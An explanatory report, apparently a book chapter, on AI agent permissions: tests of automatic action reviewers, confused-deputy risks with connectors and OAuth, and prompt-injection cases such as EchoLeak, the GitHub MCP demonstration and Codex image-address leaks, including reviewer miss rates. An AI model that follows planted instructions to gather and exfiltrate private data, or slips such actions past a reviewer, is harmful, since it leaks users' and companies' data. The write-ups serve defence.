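Apollo Research, an AI safety company in the UK, later spent two weeks inserting attacks into records of real coding sessions. The attacks covered data theft, safety-related threats and many other kinds of failure. Anthropic used the successful ones to improve the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting. Apollo then tested it again with attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The improved reviewer caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

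The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Anthropic had seen and those it hadn't. The gain on the unseen attacks is more convincing, because Anthropic couldn't have tuned the reviewer to them. If 12% of the unseen attacks had also got through at first, their new rate would be about 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.88 × 0.02 = 7.8%. Anthropic warns that the attacks were far more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so 7% isn't an estimate for everyday use.

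Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. Trajectory Labs prepared 72 scenarios without showing them to Anthropic and ran each one ten times, for 720 attempts per model. A successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or a leak of sensitive data.

| Agent | Attacks that succeeded without review | With automatic review |
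|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted almost every attack even without a reviewer, so this test can't show much about what auto mode adds. The Codex results are more informative. Auto-review cut successful attacks from 137 to 42, or by about 69%. The comparison between companies is limited because Trajectory Labs used its own browser tool and left out the protections in each company's browser extension. OpenAI also released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results.

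None of the 720 attempts succeeded, which is impressive, but they repeat the same 72 scenarios. Even if those were a random sample of possible attacks, about 4% of similar scenarios could still work.

OpenAI tested its own Auto-review on artificial cases. Trębacz and colleagues report that it denied 90.3% of actions that went beyond the user's wishes and 99.3% of prompt-injection cases that involved running an attacker's code, exposing secrets or uploading data. The prompt-injection figure falls to 90.2% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, though Auto-review rated many of the additional misses as not serious enough to block.

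Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions is the evidence closest to everyday use. Serious unrequested harm, defined as a severity of 7 or more on a scale from 0 to 10, occurred in 2.4% of flagged sessions under auto mode and 6.3% under manual approval. The rate was also lower under auto mode at every other severity level Anthropic tested. But the comparison would be misleading if Anthropic's safety systems flagged harmless sessions more often in one mode than in the other.

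### A stress test with vague requests

An independent test produced much worse results. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests about running and maintaining software systems. Each request had a clear goal but left open which targets it covered, how far the effects could spread or how much risk was acceptable. They then used an answer key showing what the user had authorised to check 253 actions that changed something.

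| | Miss rate | False-block rate |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 actions | 81.0% | – |
| The 160 actions that the reviewer checked | 70.3% | 31.9% |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%. The other 93 actions were edits to files in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review. The 70.3% figure is more relevant to connectors, because calls that change data in another service don't count as edits to project files.

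Ji and colleagues submitted the paper on 4 April 2026, so they tested the early research preview. Help Net Security's *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call* describes that version as limited to Team plans and to models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since added many rules and made Sonnet 5 the default reviewer, so the exact percentages are probably out of date. But edits in the project folder still skip the review.

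Ji and colleagues don't see their result as contradicting Anthropic's 17%, because they chose requests that were hard to interpret. Both sets of results point to the same weakness in judging how far a user's consent extends. The later tests mostly used clear attacks or obviously dangerous commands, so they can't show that Anthropic has fixed this weakness. If an owner writes "tidy up the invoice folder", for example, the agent might take this as permission to delete apparent duplicates. A clearer request would name the folder and rule out deletion. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* supports this approach.

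### Whether a check that sometimes fails is good enough

A security boundary, in the strict sense, stops a forbidden action every time. A mail service that refuses to send anything under a read-only grant is one example. An automatic reviewer isn't a boundary in this sense, because a persuasive enough argument may get a forbidden action approved. If planted text had already led 1,000 agents to attempt a harmful call, a reviewer with a 7% miss rate would let about 70 of those calls run. An attacker can also reword the text and try again, which wouldn't work against a read-only grant.

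Crosley makes this objection in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, and also reports that a researcher publicly defeated auto mode in a small number of trials in August 2026. Willison wants more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results and would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. OpenAI concedes the principle behind Crosley's objection. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect this kind of system ever to provide firm guarantees, and they add that Auto-review doesn't defend against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

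Anthropic doesn't claim a guarantee either. It argues that auto mode should be judged against what users do now, which is to approve nearly everything or turn the checks off. It has good evidence that auto mode is safer by that standard, including the experiment in which automatic review stopped 89% of dangerous commands and people stopped 13.6%. Going back to hundreds of approval requests a day would probably make most of those users less safe.

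But the comparison leaves out people who read the requests. Anthropic acknowledged at launch that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approved every action. The owner who gets one request a week, to message one accountant, could easily be that careful. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, people took 33 seconds on each of the best requests. At that rate, 52 requests would take about 29 minutes a year.

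Anthropic's evidence also doesn't show how much access the agent should have had. The reviewer's mistakes do less damage if the agent can reach only one folder than if it can reach every file the business owns. Both companies advise users to keep other limits in place. OpenAI recommends fixing the sandbox when too many harmless actions need review, so that the reviewer doesn't have to keep approving them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

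## The confused deputy: how an agent uses authority for the wrong party

A wrongly approved action can do more damage when the agent is a confused deputy with authority that the person behind the request lacks. The term comes from a compiler accident in the 1970s. The same problem can occur with connectors in several ways, some of which don't require prompt injection.

### Hardy's compiler

Tymshare sold time on its computers to outside customers. In what Hardy calls a "nearly true story", the company lost its billing records as follows:

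1. Tymshare kept a compiler, which turns source code into a form the computer can run, in a system directory called SYSX. Customers who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output.
2. Tymshare changed the compiler to collect statistics on how people used the programming language and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX.
3. To make this possible, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to any file in SYSX.
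4. SYSX also held the billing file, BILL. A customer who had come across the name entered it as the destination for debugging output.
5. The compiler asked the operating system to open BILL. The operating system found the licence and agreed, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from both Tymshare and the customer, but no way to specify to the operating system whose authority a request relied on.

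| What the compiler was writing | Authority it should have used | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics to STAT | Tymshare's licence | The write succeeded, as intended |
| Debugging output to the customer's own file | The customer's | The write succeeded, as intended |
| Debugging output to BILL | The customer's, which didn't cover BILL | The write succeeded under Tymshare's licence |

Hardy considers the obvious repairs and rejects them. The compiler couldn't refuse to write output to other directories, because customers had good reasons to send it there. It couldn't refuse all output to SYSX either, since somebody with proper access might want a file there. Banning the name BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed, and Tymshare would have to extend the ban whenever it added another sensitive file.

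The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until Tymshare added the licence. Connectors carry the same risk. An agent that summarises any document on request is harmless while it can open only public brochures, but it becomes dangerous when somebody connects the payroll folder, even though nobody has changed the agent.

To fix this, Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use. A request to open BILL under the customer's authority would then fail. But some programs soon needed more than two authorities, and programs also needed authority to use things other than files.

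### Requests that carry their own authority

The compiler's licence is an example of ambient authority, which applies to whatever a program requests without the program having to specify which permission it is using. A connector's token usually works the same way because the host attaches it to every call.

Hardy's answer was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a resource and authorises its holder to use it. Lecture notes from UT Austin compare it to a file descriptor, the handle that an operating system gives a program for an open file. With capabilities, Tymshare would have given the compiler a reference to STAT, and each customer would have given it a reference to an output file instead of a file name. A customer with no access to BILL would have had no reference to give, so the operating system wouldn't have needed a rule about BILL.

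Somebody who holds a capability can also pass on a weaker version of it. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), the central lesson of capability theory is that a holder should be able to derive less authority for a delegate, but never more. The owner of the invoice agent could give it a reference for creating files in one folder, and the agent could give a sub-agent a reference that works for only one file.

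The benefit depends on how narrow the references are. Surapani and colleagues point out that a capability for a whole email service still grants too much, and they favour capabilities that cover a single object and invocation and expire soon. In the work they reviewed, they found no framework that applies this approach all the way from the user to the service.

### When the agent picks the authority

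The compiler's programmers knew which authority each write should use but had no way to express it. An AI agent plans its actions at run time, so it also chooses which authority to use.

Suppose the owner gives the invoice agent two narrow capabilities, one to message the accountant and one to message a paper supplier about incorrect invoices. The agent can't write to anyone else, but it can still send the paper supplier the weekly summary, which includes what the owner pays other suppliers. The cause might be text planted in an invoice or an ordinary misunderstanding. Either way, the agent is using a capability it legitimately holds.

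Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DelegateGuard*, prove that this limit is general. Their prototype gives agents narrow capabilities and checks each action outside the model. Take any check that considers the holder *h*, purpose *p*, operation *o*, data labels *L* and destination *s*, but not the content *x* or its amount. Its decision has the form

allow(*h*, *p*, *o*, *L*, *s*).

Because *x* doesn't appear in the check, the check gives the same answer for a harmless message and for one that contains a secret. If an outsider can read a permitted destination, the check will let the secret through.

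The prototype's results fit the proof. Of 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within the agents' permissions, 18 leaked data when there were no checks, and 3 did when capabilities were used. Those three attacks leaked data through comments on a public code repository, where the agent was supposed to post. A monitor that searched outgoing content for secrets stopped all 26 attacks, but it also blocked 4 of 5 legitimate actions.

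Capabilities can't fix a grant that is too broad either. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one unnecessary outside destination to the original grant, 30 of 45 attacks succeeded, compared with none under the narrow grant, because the prototype enforced exactly the permissions it was given. The workflows were small and artificial, so the proportions mean little for real businesses, but an overly broad grant would cause the same problem anywhere.

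Many agents lack even this much protection. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain and LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent can call, but by default none of them firmly checks whether the values in a call are authorised. The "capability" in the title means only that a tool is available to the agent, which is much weaker than a capability in Hardy's sense.

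In a demonstration with a simulated payment service, LangChain ran a call that changed a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. The account number was in the right format and the tool was available, so nothing stopped the call. As with the name BILL, the untrusted side supplied the target and the program's own credentials supplied the authority. Developers can add a check on the values themselves, and Stripe lets them restrict what a key can do. Mellafe Zuvic's finding applies when they rely on the defaults.

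### Consent for one client, used by another

Confusion can also arise while a user is connecting a service, before the agent makes any tool call. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the example of a proxy server that connects many assistants to one outside service. Some services don't let unknown programs register automatically, so the proxy registers once and uses the same client ID for every assistant.

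Suppose the owner connects an assistant to a calendar through such a proxy. The calendar service shows its consent screen, the owner agrees, and the service stores a cookie in the owner's browser so that it can skip the screen next time. The cookie records consent for the proxy's ID, not for the assistant.

An attacker can then register a different client with the proxy and get the owner to open a link that starts a new connection. The calendar service receives the same ID and the cookie, so it skips the consent screen. The proxy sends the resulting authorization code to the attacker's client, which trades it for access to the owner's calendar. The secret that normally protects such codes from theft doesn't help, because the attacker's client started the request and so has the secret.

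The attack needs four conditions:

- The proxy uses one client ID with the outside service.
- Clients can register themselves with the proxy.
- The outside service remembers the earlier consent.
- The proxy doesn't ask for consent to each client.

The July 2026 version of the protocol deprecates this form of self-registration, but proxies that still support it remain exposed.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires such a proxy to obtain consent for each self-registered client before it contacts the outside service. The proxy must keep a list of the clients each user has approved. If a client isn't on the list, the proxy must show its own page with the client's name, the access it wants and the address that will receive the code, which must exactly match the one the client registered. If the proxy stores the decision in a cookie, the cookie must name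 the approved client, because a record only that the user "has consented" would recreate the original problem.

This gives the owner a chance to refuse, but the owner still has to notice that something is wrong. An attacker could presumably register a client under a familiar name, so the address may be a more useful clue than the name.

### Why a connector must not pass on its token

An MCP server often needs data from another service. For example, the owner's bookkeeping connector may have to look up payments in a separate accounting system. The MCP specification forbids the server from simply forwarding the token it received from the assistant, a shortcut known as token passthrough.

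The accounting system might accept a forwarded token as if it belonged to the bookkeeping server, or as if the server had already checked it. If neither company checks the token properly, a thief could use a stolen one to extract data through the server. Forwarding also makes an incident harder to investigate, since the accounting system's log may attribute the requests to the wrong program. Limits on how often a client may call can also fail, because they depend on identifying the client.

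Model Context Protocol therefore treats the two connections separately. If the accounting system requires OAuth, the server must get another token from that system's authorization server. The accounting system can then identify the program connecting to it and cut off only that program.

But a separate token doesn't necessarily identify the person who made the request. *OAuth in MCP*, a May 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, notes that the specification forbids passthrough but doesn't define how a server should act for a user in the next service. Developers had asked for explicit support for token exchange, in which a server trades the user's token for a new one that is valid in the next service and still represents that user. In the meantime, according to the post, companies were improvising. The easiest workaround is to give the server one powerful account and use it for every user, which creates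 another confused deputy.

### Agents that run on somebody else's account

Suppose the business owner builds an agent that searches the company's files, connects it using the owner's account and shares it with a part-time bookkeeper. The owner can open 400 files, but the bookkeeper can open only 30. If the bookkeeper asks what the company paid its lawyer in March, the agent can search all 400. The bookkeeper hasn't tricked anyone and may not know that the answer came from a restricted file.

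The effective permission of an agent was earlier the overlap of the user's own rights, the provider grant and the assistant setting. With a shared account, the rights of the person who asks drop out of the formula. Let *R*ₐ be the actions open to the account the agent uses and *R*ₚ those open to the person asking. The agent can do

*E* = *R*ₐ ∩ *G* ∩ *S*,

although the person should get only

*E* = *R*ₚ ∩ *R*ₐ ∩ *G* ∩ *S*.

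For the bookkeeper, the second formula reduces 400 files to 30. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* proposes the same principle for longer chains, limiting an agent to authority that everyone in the chain shares. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, Siu, He and colleagues (2026) represent permissions as a network of links between parties and resources, with agents having their own links. A check on the agent's link to the lawyer's invoice would succeed, so a system also has to check for a link between the bookkeeper and the invoice, which is missing here.

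The overlap doesn't help when the owner uses the agent. The owner can open all 400 files, so a stranger's planted text could still steer the agent to any of them.

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, lets the person who makes an agent connect its tools with their own credentials. Microsoft warns that this could expose data or capabilities to people who shouldn't have them. In the TechNadu interview *How Microsoft Copilot Studio Creator Permissions Expand the Blast Radius*, Simon Maxwell-Stewart of the security company BeyondTrust says the maker's credentials are the default. Maxwell-Stewart thinks most organisations give these agents more access than they realise, because access builds up through separate tools and data sources. He gives no figures to support this, and BeyondTrust sells products that control privileged access, but Microsoft's warning confirms the basic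 problem.

The risk grows when a maker publishes the agent where many colleagues can use it, such as Teams, Microsoft's chat program. BeyondTrust regards this as the biggest risk of lateral movement, in which somebody whose account has few permissions gains the access of an account with more.

Administrators can now block makers' credentials. A Microsoft notice on the website of the IT company Itelio gives 25 August 2026 as the general release date. With the block on, an agent's tools can use only the credentials of the person using the agent. The block is off by default, so agents can still use makers' credentials unless an administrator turns it on.

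If an agent uses each person's credentials, everybody needs an account in the connected service and has to approve the connection. A task that runs overnight also has no obvious requester whose credentials the agent could use. For such work, a separate account with access to a few suitable files is probably better than the account of whoever built the agent.

### Whose connectors Claude Tag uses

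Claude Tag, Anthropic's public beta, lets people in a Slack channel give Claude work by mentioning it. Members add personal connectors to their own Claude accounts, while an administrator attaches channel connectors. The two types have opposite rules about who may use them.

| Who starts the work | Personal connectors Claude may use | Channel connectors |
|---|---|---|
| The owner, in a channel | The owner's, with the owner's permission | Available |
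| The bookkeeper, in the same channel | The bookkeeper's, with the bookkeeper's permission | Available |
| Claude itself, for example in a routine | None | Available |

If the owner and the bookkeeper each ask Claude for a free slot on Thursday, Claude can check the calendar of the person who asked. The bookkeeper can't use the owner's calendar connector, even by replying in the thread where Claude is working for the owner. Claude receives such replies as information about the task, and Anthropic has designed it not to let them redirect the work. That design is a weaker protection than the rule on whose connectors Claude may use.

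A channel connector uses the account that the administrator set up for Claude in that service, so Claude can reach whatever that account can reach, no matter who asks. Claude can therefore summarise a document for someone who couldn't open it directly. This can be reasonable if the account contains only material that everyone in the channel may see. An account with access to the whole company's files would recreate the bookkeeper problem, because anyone in the channel could use Claude to read files they aren't allowed to see.

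The rule for personal connectors limits who can direct them, but everyone in the channel can read what Claude posts. The owner can review every result before Claude posts it or rely on the automatic check for sensitive content, which doesn't consider whether the other members have the same access as the owner. For a question about salaries, the owner would do better to review the answer or ask in a private message.

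A member can save either choice for future requests in every channel. This creates a standing permission tied to one requester, a limit that ordinary OAuth scopes don't express.

### Work data in a personal Claude account

A user can also give authority to the wrong one of their own accounts. Bold Security's *Account Confusion Risk in Claude Connectors Allows Corporate Data Exfiltration* gives the example of an employee with a work Slack account and two Claude accounts, one from the employer and one private. The employer has approved Claude's Slack connector. If the employee adds the connector while signed in to the private Claude account and approves Slack's access request, that Claude account can read the company's Slack messages.

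Slack's consent screen can't show the employee which Claude account will receive the access, because Anthropic's servers use the same client ID for every Claude user. Slack can identify Claude as the requester and the Slack user who is approving the request, but only Anthropic determines which Claude account receives the access. The MCP proxy case also involves a shared client ID, but there the attacker reuses an old consent, while here the employee gives a new one.

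The private account can read only what the employee could already read, but the company loses control of that data. The company's agreements with Anthropic, such as a promise not to train models on its data, don't cover the private account. Copies of messages stay in the account's chat history after the employee leaves, and other connectors on the account could send the data to services the company has never checked.

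Bold Security thinks accidents are most likely when people keep work and private browser windows open side by side. The desktop app makes them less likely, because the Claude account in the browser must match the one in the app. Bold Security published the finding because it considers this a design choice, which Anthropic's channels for reporting vulnerabilities don't cover. Its report gives no count of real cases.

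Anthropic now lets Enterprise customers stop people from connecting work accounts to Claude accounts outside the organisation. According to Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise*, the organisation first proves that it owns its email domain. When somebody connects a supported service, Claude checks the email address of the account in that service. Claude blocks the connection if the address belongs to the organisation but the Claude account doesn't. The restriction covers 21 connectors, including Slack, Gmail, Google Drive and Microsoft 365.

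This weakens Bold Security's claim that only software on the employee's device can tell the two accounts apart. Anthropic can also tell them apart if the outside service shares the user's identity. Bold Security sells software for that purpose, so it has an interest in making that claim.

The restriction has several gaps. If a service doesn't share the user's identity, Claude allows the connection. Administrators aren't notified of blocked attempts, and employees can still connect private services to their work accounts. Anthropic presents the setting as protection against accidents, not deliberate copying, which seems right, since a determined employee could also paste messages into a private chat.

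Connections made before an administrator turned on the setting also stay in place. Slack can't distinguish them from approved ones because they all have the same client ID. To remove them, an organisation could revoke every Claude connection in Slack and ask employees to reconnect. The restriction would then apply to each new attempt, but revoking every connection would also interrupt everyone who had connected the right account.

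## How prompt injection exploits permissions already given

Prompt injection can make an agent serve an attacker even when the agent runs on the right account, for the right user, with only that user's access. The attacker places instructions in text that the agent reads while working. If the agent reads mail, the attacker can do this by sending an email. The attacker doesn't need a password or token because the agent already has one.

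### Why a model can't reliably tell instructions from data

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack in which a database runs a customer's input as part of a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately, so the database never treats the input as a command.

Language models have no equivalent separation. Before the invoice agent chooses its next tool call, the host joins the owner's request, the tool descriptions and the text of every opened invoice into one sequence of tokens (small pieces of text). Markers show which part came from the owner, and training can teach the model to give that part more weight. But the model processes the markers and the invoices in the same calculation, so the markers can't stop a line in an invoice from affecting the result. Willison (2025) concludes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*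 that models can't reliably rank instructions by where they came from.

Removing everything that looks like an instruction wouldn't work either, because invoices routinely contain instructions. A supplier may ask for payment within 30 days or give a new address for queries, and the agent has to pass these lines on to the accountant without acting on them. Planted text can look just as ordinary. Reddy and Gujral (2025) point out in *EchoLeak*, a case study of an attack on Microsoft's assistant, that nobody can clean free-form language as strictly as structured input. Models' responses also vary from run to run, so an agent that ignored a planted line one Friday might follow it the next.

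Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed, and recent models resist far more attempts than older ones. But in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) doesn't expect Google to find a permanent fix, because both the agents and the attacks keep changing.

### Why a valid token doesn't help

Suppose the owner has set all mail and file tools to "Always allow", and one of the four Friday invoices contains planted text that asks for the company's contracts. If the model follows it, the run might include these calls:

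| Tool call | Provider grant | Assistant setting | Part of the Friday task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the mailbox for this week's invoices | Covers it | Always allow | Yes |
| Open the supplier's invoice | Covers it | Always allow | Yes |
| Search the files for contracts | Covers it | Always allow | No |
| Open the contracts | Covers it | Always allow | No |
| Send their contents to an outside address | Covers it | Always allow | No |

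The permission checks give the same result in all five rows. Each request comes from the right program, with an unexpired token that the right authorization server issued for this service. Nobody has stolen anything, and the mail service's log shows an ordinary message from the owner's account. Shorter token lifetimes wouldn't have prevented the attack, since the agent would have renewed its token as usual.

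Let *E* again be the agent's effective permission, *I* the actions that the task requires, and *U* the part of *E* that runs without a request for approval. Planted text can then lead the agent to any unwanted action in

*E* \ *I*,

and nobody sees a request beforehand for those in

*U* \ *I*.

Setting the send tool to "Always allow" puts every possible message into *U*, although the Friday task needs to send only one a week. Changing the setting to "Needs approval" removes sending from *U*, but the searches for contracts still run unseen.

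Surapani and colleagues therefore treat prompt injection as a way around authorization as well as a weakness of the model. They distinguish records of who holds authority and who passed it to whom from records of where each piece of content came from and where it may go. A token is a record of the first kind. It shows that the owner gave the agent access to the mailbox, but it can't show that a supplier's invoice prompted the search for contracts. In their view, a sound authorization decision needs both kinds of record at the time of the tool call.

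### The lethal trifecta

The attacker can steal the contracts only because the agent can read private files, reads text that strangers wrote, and can send information out. Willison calls this combination the lethal trifecta. If the agent couldn't read private files, there would be nothing worth stealing. If it didn't read strangers' text, the attacker couldn't reach the model, and if it couldn't send information out, the contracts would stay inside the business.

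Users can easily assemble the trifecta without noticing, because they approve connectors one at a time. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives the example of a company that connects Confluence, which holds its internal articles, and Zendesk, where it answers customers. The Confluence connector only reads, while the Zendesk connector reads customers' tickets and replies to them. Each looks reasonable alone, but with both enabled, a customer can file a ticket whose text leads the agent to look up an internal article and post it in the reply. A user with ten connectors has approved each one, but no consent screen covers any of the 45 possible pairs.

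A single connector can also be enough for an attack. A mail connector with permission to send lets an agent read private messages, exposes it to text from strangers and gives it a way to send data out. Built-in functions can supply some of these too. Web search brings in text from strangers and sends requests to outside services, so connecting a private file store to an assistant that already has web search may give it all three.

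Willison doubts that filters can make agents safe from prompt injection, and notes that products which claim to catch 95% of attacks would fail by the standards of web security. Vendors usually respond to a reported leak by closing the route through which the data left. OpenAI applied this approach more generally in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which limits outbound requests, though planted text may still influence an answer. Closing every route is difficult. In November 2026, The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* reported a flaw, since patched, that let data out despite these limits.

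### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on Willison's idea and turns it into a design rule. Until somebody finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of these properties within one session:

- **A**: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B**: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C**: it can change state or communicate externally.

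Property C is broader than Willison's third ability. The trifecta describes how an attacker steals data, while the Rule of Two also covers damage, such as deleted files. In the Friday task, only the message to the accountant counts under Willison's version, because saving an invoice in a private folder sends nothing out. The four saves also count under Meta's definition, because they change the file store. Confirming every action under C would therefore mean five requests a week instead of one.

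Meta and Willison also differ on what approval can achieve. Meta allows an agent to have all three properties if somebody supervises it, either by approving its actions or through "another reliable means of validation". Willison advises ordinary users to avoid the combination altogether, without exception. His caution fits somebody who faces dozens of requests a day, since people in Anthropic's experiment refused few dangerous commands and Meta itself warns that a user may confirm blindly. Meta's exception seems reasonable for somebody who approves one message a week and sees the address and full text on the screen.

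The Friday agent has all three properties. The owner could remove one of them, at different costs:

| Property removed | Change to the task | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A | The agent opens mail only from known suppliers | Someone who takes over a supplier's mailbox can still plant text |
| B | The agent works in a separate mailbox that receives only invoices | The invoices themselves could leak |
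| C | The agent can send only to the accountant and save only in one folder | The accountant could receive the wrong data |

In Meta's email example, a list of trusted recipients counts as a restriction on C. This is probably the best choice for the owner, because the agent could still do the whole task and would lose only the ability to write to people who aren't on the list. However, ordinary scopes and per-tool settings can't impose this limit. The separate mailbox is easier to set up with existing products, but the agent's access to the file store would have to be equally narrow.

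An agent may also move from one pair of properties to another within a session. In Meta's example, an agent first browses the internet, then gains access to internal systems and at the same moment permanently loses the ability to communicate outside. Text from a hostile web page may still influence the agent, but the agent can no longer send data out. Starting a new session can also help, as long as it doesn't load notes, files or memories from the old one that contain the planted text.

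The rule doesn't cover every risk. Meta excludes spam, ordinary mistakes and misleading answers, for example. An agent without access to private data could still post a scammer's link wherever it has permission to post.

### How a read-only permission leaks data

A search sends information as well as retrieving it. The company that runs the service receives the query and can store it. If the query contains a customer's name and contract value, the company receives both, even if the search finds nothing.

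The security blog Embrace The Red tested this in *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, using ChatGPT's deep research feature, which works on a question for ten minutes or more without human involvement. At the time, OpenAI accepted custom connectors for the feature only if they offered exactly two tools, search and fetch. The blog connected Linear, a service for tracking software projects, and a custom connector that recorded everything it received. The user had approved both sources and asked for a table of open issues.

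The agent read the Linear tickets, some of which contained planted text. It then sent information from the tickets to the custom connector as search queries. One query combined the details of a live system with login credentials that the agent had collected from several tickets. A ticket left over from an earlier security test also led the agent to look for a way to post to Slack, although nobody had aimed that text at ChatGPT.

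ChatGPT requested confirmation before searching the two sources, but not for individual queries, and the initial request did not show what it would send to them. The activity panel did show each query, so a user who watched the whole run might have noticed the leak. Embrace The Red describes the leak as a consequence of letting one agent use several sources and mentions no patch. OpenAI's restriction did prevent custom connectors from offering tools that directly change or delete data. The test was done in the feature's early months, so the feature may behave differently now.

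The same weakness affects tools that open web pages, because a web address can contain data. In Atlassian's assistant Rovo, a planted instruction led the agent to add project tickets and internal documents to an address on the attacker's site and then open that address. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* found that the attack needed no approval and worked even when an administrator had turned off web search, because that setting didn't disable the tool for opening pages. Atlassian hadn't fixed the flaw more than two months after PromptArmor reported it in May.

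Anthropic had anticipated this problem in Claude's tool for opening pages, which accepted only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned. It made an exception for links on pages that Claude had already opened. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, describes how the researcher Ayush Paul used this exception to learn a user's name, home city and employer. Claude never wrote any of these into an address. They leaked through its choice of which links to follow. A choice among *k* links can carry up to

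log₂ *k* bits,

so 26 links are enough for one letter at a time (about 4.7 bits). Anthropic has since removed the exception.

Settings such as ChatGPT's "Allow read actions" let searches run without asking the user for approval, but a search query can itself disclose private data. Searching the user's mailbox reveals little to the mail provider, which already stores the messages. Sending the same words to an unknown third party's connector discloses them to that party. Whether an action only reads is therefore less important than whether the company receiving the request already has the data in it.

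### Leaks that never reach the permission check

In the leaks through search and web pages, the agent made a tool call, so the host had a chance to stop it. In EchoLeak, the data left without a tool call, when the assistant displayed its answer.

EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which had permission to read every email and file that the employee using it could open but couldn't send email on its own. An attacker could send the employee a message with hidden instructions and wait until the employee asked Copilot about something else. If Copilot retrieved the message along with internal files, it would put confidential details in the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's app would then fetch the image automatically, sending the details to the attacker.

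Copilot wouldn't have asked the employee for confirmation, because displaying an answer doesn't require it. A request for approval before reading wouldn't have helped much, since it would have shown Copilot searching for material to answer the employee's own question. The attack got past three other defences: a filter for planted instructions, a filter for outside links and a list of sites that could supply images.

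Aim Labs, the research team that discovered EchoLeak, reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers didn't have to do anything, and published an advisory on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral call it the first real-world exploit of its kind. That is true in the sense that it worked on a widely used product, but Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against a victim.

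The same kind of leak appeared in OpenAI's Codex almost a year later. PromptArmor's *Codex Exfiltrates Connector Data* describes a user who had connected a mailbox and asked Codex to help review the messages. One message, sent by an outsider, contained planted text. Codex produced an image address that included the contents of other emails, and loading the image submitted those contents to the attacker's online form. The emails in the demonstration included legal correspondence and financial plans.

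Again, the user saw no confirmation after making the original request, and Codex didn't display the planted message during its review. PromptArmor reported the flaw on 21 April 2026 and published its findings a month later. OpenAI has fixed the flaw. In July, NVD's *CVE-2026-14898* (2026), an entry in the US government's database of software flaws, described the same kind of leak in the Codex app for macOS. The entry lists data from connected tools among the information at risk and reports no known real attacks.

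The agent leaked the data without using a send tool, so neither Copilot's user nor Codex's could have prevented the leak by setting that tool to "Needs approval". The formula for *E* leaves out this kind of leak because it counts only tool calls. To prevent such leaks, the host's developer has to control what the app loads when it displays an answer.

### When a confirmation could have helped

The GitHub demonstration in Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is a better test of per-action confirmation. A programmer had connected Claude Desktop to GitHub and given it access to one public and several private repositories, which store code and documents. Anybody can report a problem in a public repository by opening an issue. The programmer asked Claude to look at the open issues, one of which contained planted text.

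Claude read the issue, then the private repositories. It then opened a pull request (a proposed change) in the public repository, where anyone could read about the programmer's private projects, salary and plan to move to South America. Invariant Labs, a security company, had set up the repositories for the demonstration.

By default, Claude Desktop asked the user to confirm each tool call. The first request, to read the public issues, would have matched what the programmer wanted. The next would have been to read a private repository unrelated to the task. The last would have been to publish text that included a salary, which the programmer could have seen if the request showed the full inputs. An attentive programmer therefore had two good chances to stop the leak. Choosing "Always Allow", as Invariant Labs says many users do, would have removed both.

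GitHub couldn't fix the problem with a patch, because its server had correctly carried out valid requests. Invariant Labs recommended giving agents access to fewer repositories and limiting each session to one repository. The company sells software that enforces such rules, but its advice doesn't depend on that software, since a token limited to the public repository would also have prevented the leak. In August 2025 GitHub (2025) began scanning tool calls that involve public repositories for passwords and keys. This blocks a serious kind of leak, but a scan for credentials presumably wouldn't detect a salary or a plan to move abroad.

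Exceptions to confirmation can also create security gaps. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork asks before it sends an email or a Teams message, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found in May 2026 that it didn't ask when the recipient was the user. Users couldn't change this. The exception seems sensible because a message to oneself shouldn't be able to leak anything.

In PromptArmor's demonstration, the agent could read the user's files in Microsoft's cloud. The user had also given it a skill, which is a file of instructions for a recurring job, from the internet. An attacker had planted five of the file's 81 lines. When the user asked for a review of the week's work, the agent sent the user a Teams message with hidden images. The image addresses contained links that let anyone download the user's files, and opening the message sent these links to the attacker.

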